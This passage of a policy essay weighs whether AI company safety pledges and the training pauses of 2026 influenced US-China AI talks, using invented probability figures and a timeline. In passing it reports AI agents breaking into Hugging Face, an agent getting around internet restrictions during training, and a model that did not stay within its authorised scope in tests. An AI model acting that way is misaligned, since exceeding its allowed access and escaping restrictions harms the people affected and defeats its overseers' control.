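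Company pledges might also give governments shared terms for AI risks, since two states can't restrict dangerous models until they roughly agree on which dangers they mean. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that talks with China could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Many companies' frameworks cover the same risks, but ministers had named similar ones at Bletchley and Seoul, so Bessent didn't necessarily take his list from companies.

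The two governments don't even share a name for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders would call it "super intelligence", according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

The argument from rehearsed procedures is stronger. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that before an incident channel can work, both governments need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The governments then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Companies have practised parts of this. If Zhipu's emergency arrangements work as the company claims, a Chinese official who had to warn Washington about an out-of-control GLM agent in American systems would at least know whom to call.

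The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out a theory of how such small steps could spread in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He proposed that one side in the Cold War announce a modest concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the other side to reciprocate, without making the concession depend on a response. The step had to be easy to verify and too small to endanger the side taking it. If the rival reciprocated, the next step could be larger, but if it took advantage, the first side would respond firmly and try again later.

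The usual example is President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. That August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. They had been negotiating for years, though, so it is hard to say how much the announcement contributed.

A company could take the kind of step Osgood described by publishing a threshold and inviting foreign competitors to publish theirs. Signing a joint pledge is a weaker version of that step, because all the signatories act at the same time and outsiders can verify little.

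### What a signature is worth

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome, but a rival has reason to doubt it. A costly signal is an act that an insincere company would lose too much by imitating.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival government sees a 30% chance that a foreign AI company is sincere, meaning that it would withhold a model it could not make safe. Sincere companies sign a safety pledge 90% of the time, and insincere ones sign 80% of the time because signing requires little of them and brings good publicity.

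Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 are sincere, and 270 of those sign. Of the 700 insincere companies, 560 sign. So 270 of the 830 companies that sign are sincere, and a signature raises the rival's estimate that a company is sincere only from 30% to about 33%.

Each company that signed is now committed to publishing a safety framework. Sincere companies fail to publish one 40% of the time, perhaps because they are small or slow, and insincere companies fail 80% of the time. As a result, 108 sincere and 448 insincere companies signed but published no framework. The chance that any given company in this group is sincere is 108 / 556, or about 19%.

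| What the rival sees (invented figures) | Sincere companies | Insincere companies | Chance of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The company doesn't sign | 30 | 140 | 18% |
| It signs | 270 | 560 | 33% |
| It signs and publishes a framework | 162 | 112 | 59% |
| It signs and publishes nothing | 108 | 448 | 19% |

In this example, a company that signs but doesn't publish a framework appears about as sincere as it would have if it had never signed. Publishing a framework is much stronger evidence of sincerity than signing, because insincere companies are much less willing to write one.

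A silent company could still regain credibility by making a visible sacrifice, such as publicly halting work on a valuable model. If 30% of the silent but sincere companies did this at some point, compared with 5% of the silent insincere ones, about 32 sincere and 22 insincere companies would have halted work. A company that halted would then have a 59% chance of being sincere, the same as one that published a framework.

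The result depends heavily on why companies stay silent. If sincere companies feared that foreign officials would use their test results against them, they might fail to publish 70% of the time instead of 40%. The chance that a silent company is sincere would then be 189 / 637, or about 30%, the same figure the rival started with. Zhipu, which is on the US Entity List, may be in this position. Its signature may also have been stronger evidence of sincerity than the one in the example, because no other Chinese company signed in May 2024 and signing was evidently not automatic in China.

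In a 1997 article on foreign policy, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilise troops, or it can tie its hands, so that it would suffer later if it backed down. An AI company sinks costs when it pauses training, and publishing an exact threshold ties its hands only if someone will punish it for crossing that threshold.

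California's fines now make companies' promises enforceable to some extent, but China has no comparable law. This is a problem for the idea that companies should act before governments, because people abroad may believe a company's promise only after its own government has made it enforceable.

### Why companies may be unable to go first

A company can't bind its government to a pledge, even if the company is sincere. If the hypothetical rival were 59% confident that a company was sincere, and gave a sincere company even odds of being allowed to withhold a model, it would be about 30% confident that the company would withhold it. Chinese companies answer to regulators and often to state investors. The American government can also restrict its companies. On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump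 touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Governments also act against companies that have made safety promises, as Washington did when it sanctioned Zhipu. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres. Such rentals could have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to a Washington think tank's estimate in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The restrictions apply to China as a whole, so a Chinese company that has signed a pledge presumably gets no relief.

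Washington may have good reasons for these measures. But they weaken the incentive that Osgood's idea depends on, because a Chinese company that makes a concession can't expect Washington to make one in return.

Beijing has also rejected the premise that companies can lead. In September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said, "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Guo wanted the United Nations to play the main role. China is also building a coalition of governments. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none a major Western democracy.

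Governments in that coalition have reason to suspect the motives of companies that lead on safety. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded developers could easily comply with the regime of extensive testing and coordinated pace that OpenAI and Anthropic favour. Pakistan, a founding member of the organisation, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. A Chinese start-up that depends on open weights could easily see an American proposal for strict common thresholds the same way.

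### Talks between governments, 2023 to 2026

If company pledges helped governments reach agreements, those agreements should come later and show some influence from the pledges. The table lists both in chronological order.

| Date | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | | Anthropic adopts its safety framework |
| November 2023 | The United States and China sign the Bletchley Declaration | |
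| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva | |
| 21 May 2024 | | Sixteen developers sign the Seoul commitments |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans should make decisions on nuclear use | |
| December 2024 | | Seventeen Chinese companies sign the AIIA commitments |
| February 2025 | China supports the Paris statement; the United States does not | Safety frameworks fall due |
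| April 2026 | | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to trusted partners |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to open a dialogue on AI | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI and Anthropic report pauses; Zhipu delays the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| September 2026 | The two governments agree on an incident channel and further talks | Amodei publishes an essay on slowing down |
| November 2026 | Trump announces "joint guardrails" with Xi | |

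The first two agreements or talks between the governments came before Seoul, so the Seoul commitments can't have caused them. They may instead have influenced the commitments. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments including China's encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, which is close to what companies promised six months later.

The Geneva talks took place a week before the Seoul summit. The two delegations discussed technological risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to a Chinese state radio report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2024). The talks led to little. China's commerce ministry described the meeting in September 2026 as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Yicai (2026). The Geneva talks had taken place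 outside that framework, so the ministry was right, but its description suggests that the earlier effort had not continued.

Six months after the Seoul summit, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The company pledges probably did not lead to this agreement, because the Seoul commitments contain nothing about nuclear command. AI companies don't decide whether to launch missiles, so the two presidents could agree without waiting for them.

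### What started the 2026 talks?

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said the countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The article links the growing concern about cyberattacks to Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public.

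Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is the best case for a company's influence. Anthropic gave up sales by doing so, which made its warning about the danger more believable than a press release would have been. But officials may have reacted to what Mythos could do, and they might have been just as worried if Anthropic had released it. The decision also came almost two years after the Seoul commitments, and there is no evidence that either government treated it as fulfilling a pledge.

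The companies' accidents influenced the incident channel more visibly than their general promises of safety, because the accidents gave the governments a concrete problem to discuss. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Triolo suggested that the governments would likely use the channel if an autonomous agent entered websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

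China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI and trade in New York on 20 September. Roytburg reports that the American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for something similar. Two days later, the US government announced the incident channel.

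The American side most likely made its proposal three days before Amodei's speech, so the speech probably didn't prompt it. But he had called for global cooperation in an essay on 12 September, so he or other industry figures may have influenced officials earlier. The public evidence shows only that the company and the government were asking for similar things in the same month.

Official texts show little influence from Seoul either. The Seoul Declaration and the Paris statement both mention company pledges, but the United States endorsed only the first and China only the second. Mint and InfoCom describe the September agreement as covering AI's risks and benefits and communication about incidents. Neither account mentions company frameworks or thresholds for withholding a model.

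The governments had also left most details open, including which incidents would justify using the channel and what information they would share, according to InfoCom. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said this limited result may already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

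### The pauses of 2026

In summer 2026, American companies paused some of their training and evaluations, a much bigger step than signing a pledge. On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepared its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

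OpenAI went further in September. After one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withholding a finished model because of the company's own safety tests is roughly what commitment IV requires.

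These steps give competitors time to catch up. But they don't prove that OpenAI would hold back for safety alone. Its first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, when a company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might also have stopped. In the invented example, a larger share of insincere companies would halt after such an accident, so the halt would be weaker evidence of sincerity.

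A foreign government also has to take OpenAI's word for what it paused. Amodei partly addresses this problem in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

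This exchange is the closest the companies came to Osgood's method, in that one announced a limited step and a rival promised to do the same. But both are American and answer to the same government. Evaluators inside Anthropic might reassure OpenAI, but the Chinese government would probably want to know who chose them and whether a Chinese expert could check their findings.

Amodei's essay and "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July, required less sacrifice than a pause. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. As Roytburg notes, this undercuts the usual claim that companies can't escape a race.

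### How China responded

Chinese officials responded to the American warnings on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay. Guo said that his ministry had noted "recent remarks by some in the US AI industry". He called for safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and pointed to China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released the day before. His response was friendlier than that of Trump, who had just dismissed concerns about AI as a scam.

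But Guo didn't offer a Chinese pause in return, and work on the framework he cited must have begun well before the essay appeared. ETV Bharat ran the headline "Beijing Hits Back At Anthropic CEO's Call To Curb China's AI Development", so Beijing apparently saw at least part of Amodei's message as an attempt to hold China back. Osgood's method works badly when an invitation to slow down comes with a demand to restrain the other side.

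China had also shown interest in talks before most of the American steps. On 24 July, four days before the open letter, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was ready to act on the leaders' consensus on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). The leaders had reached that consensus in May, so neither the letter nor the August pauses can explain why the dialogue began.

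Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is the step by a Chinese company that looks most like a response to OpenAI. Zhipu announced the delay on 14 August, a week after OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on its Astra model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). But OpenAI did not announce its own two-week training pause until 18 August. Zhipu attributed its delay to GLM-5.3's ability to attack software, which is a sufficient reason without any American example.

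Zhipu's chief executive endorsed a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, so interest in restraint at the company predates the American pauses. That endorsement still falls far short of a Chinese developer publicly offering to halt if OpenAI or Anthropic did the same. Such an offer would be much better evidence that restraint by companies can spread between the United States and China.

### Shenzhen and the promised guardrails

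Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump said, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing.

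This was a change from September, when Trump had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Company promises are only one possible reason for the change. KJZZ reports that growing technology outages in the United States had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and that midterm voters from both parties had opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Either the outages or the voters' opposition could have made him more willing to talk about limits.

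Bessent described a more specific agreement on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower, because it could let an AI system decide on a small strike. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the talks included the agreement, so they don't resolve the difference.

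Company pledges may have more influence on the technical work that follows. Before the summit, Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Companies have developed many of those tests, and several have written down what they do with the results. Government institutes such as CAISI and AISI have their own methods, but they also need to know how developers work. China could contribute CAICT's tests and the Shanghai template with its yellow and red lines. It would have more to offer if Zhipu had published a framework showing how a Chinese company applies such lines to a real model.

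The two sides scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026). Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). If they put the guardrails in writing, the wording will be a better test of Singer's idea than the order of events has been. A rule requiring each country's developers to set thresholds and withhold models that exceed them would closely follow the Seoul commitments, while a promise to warn each other about accidents would draw on them much less.
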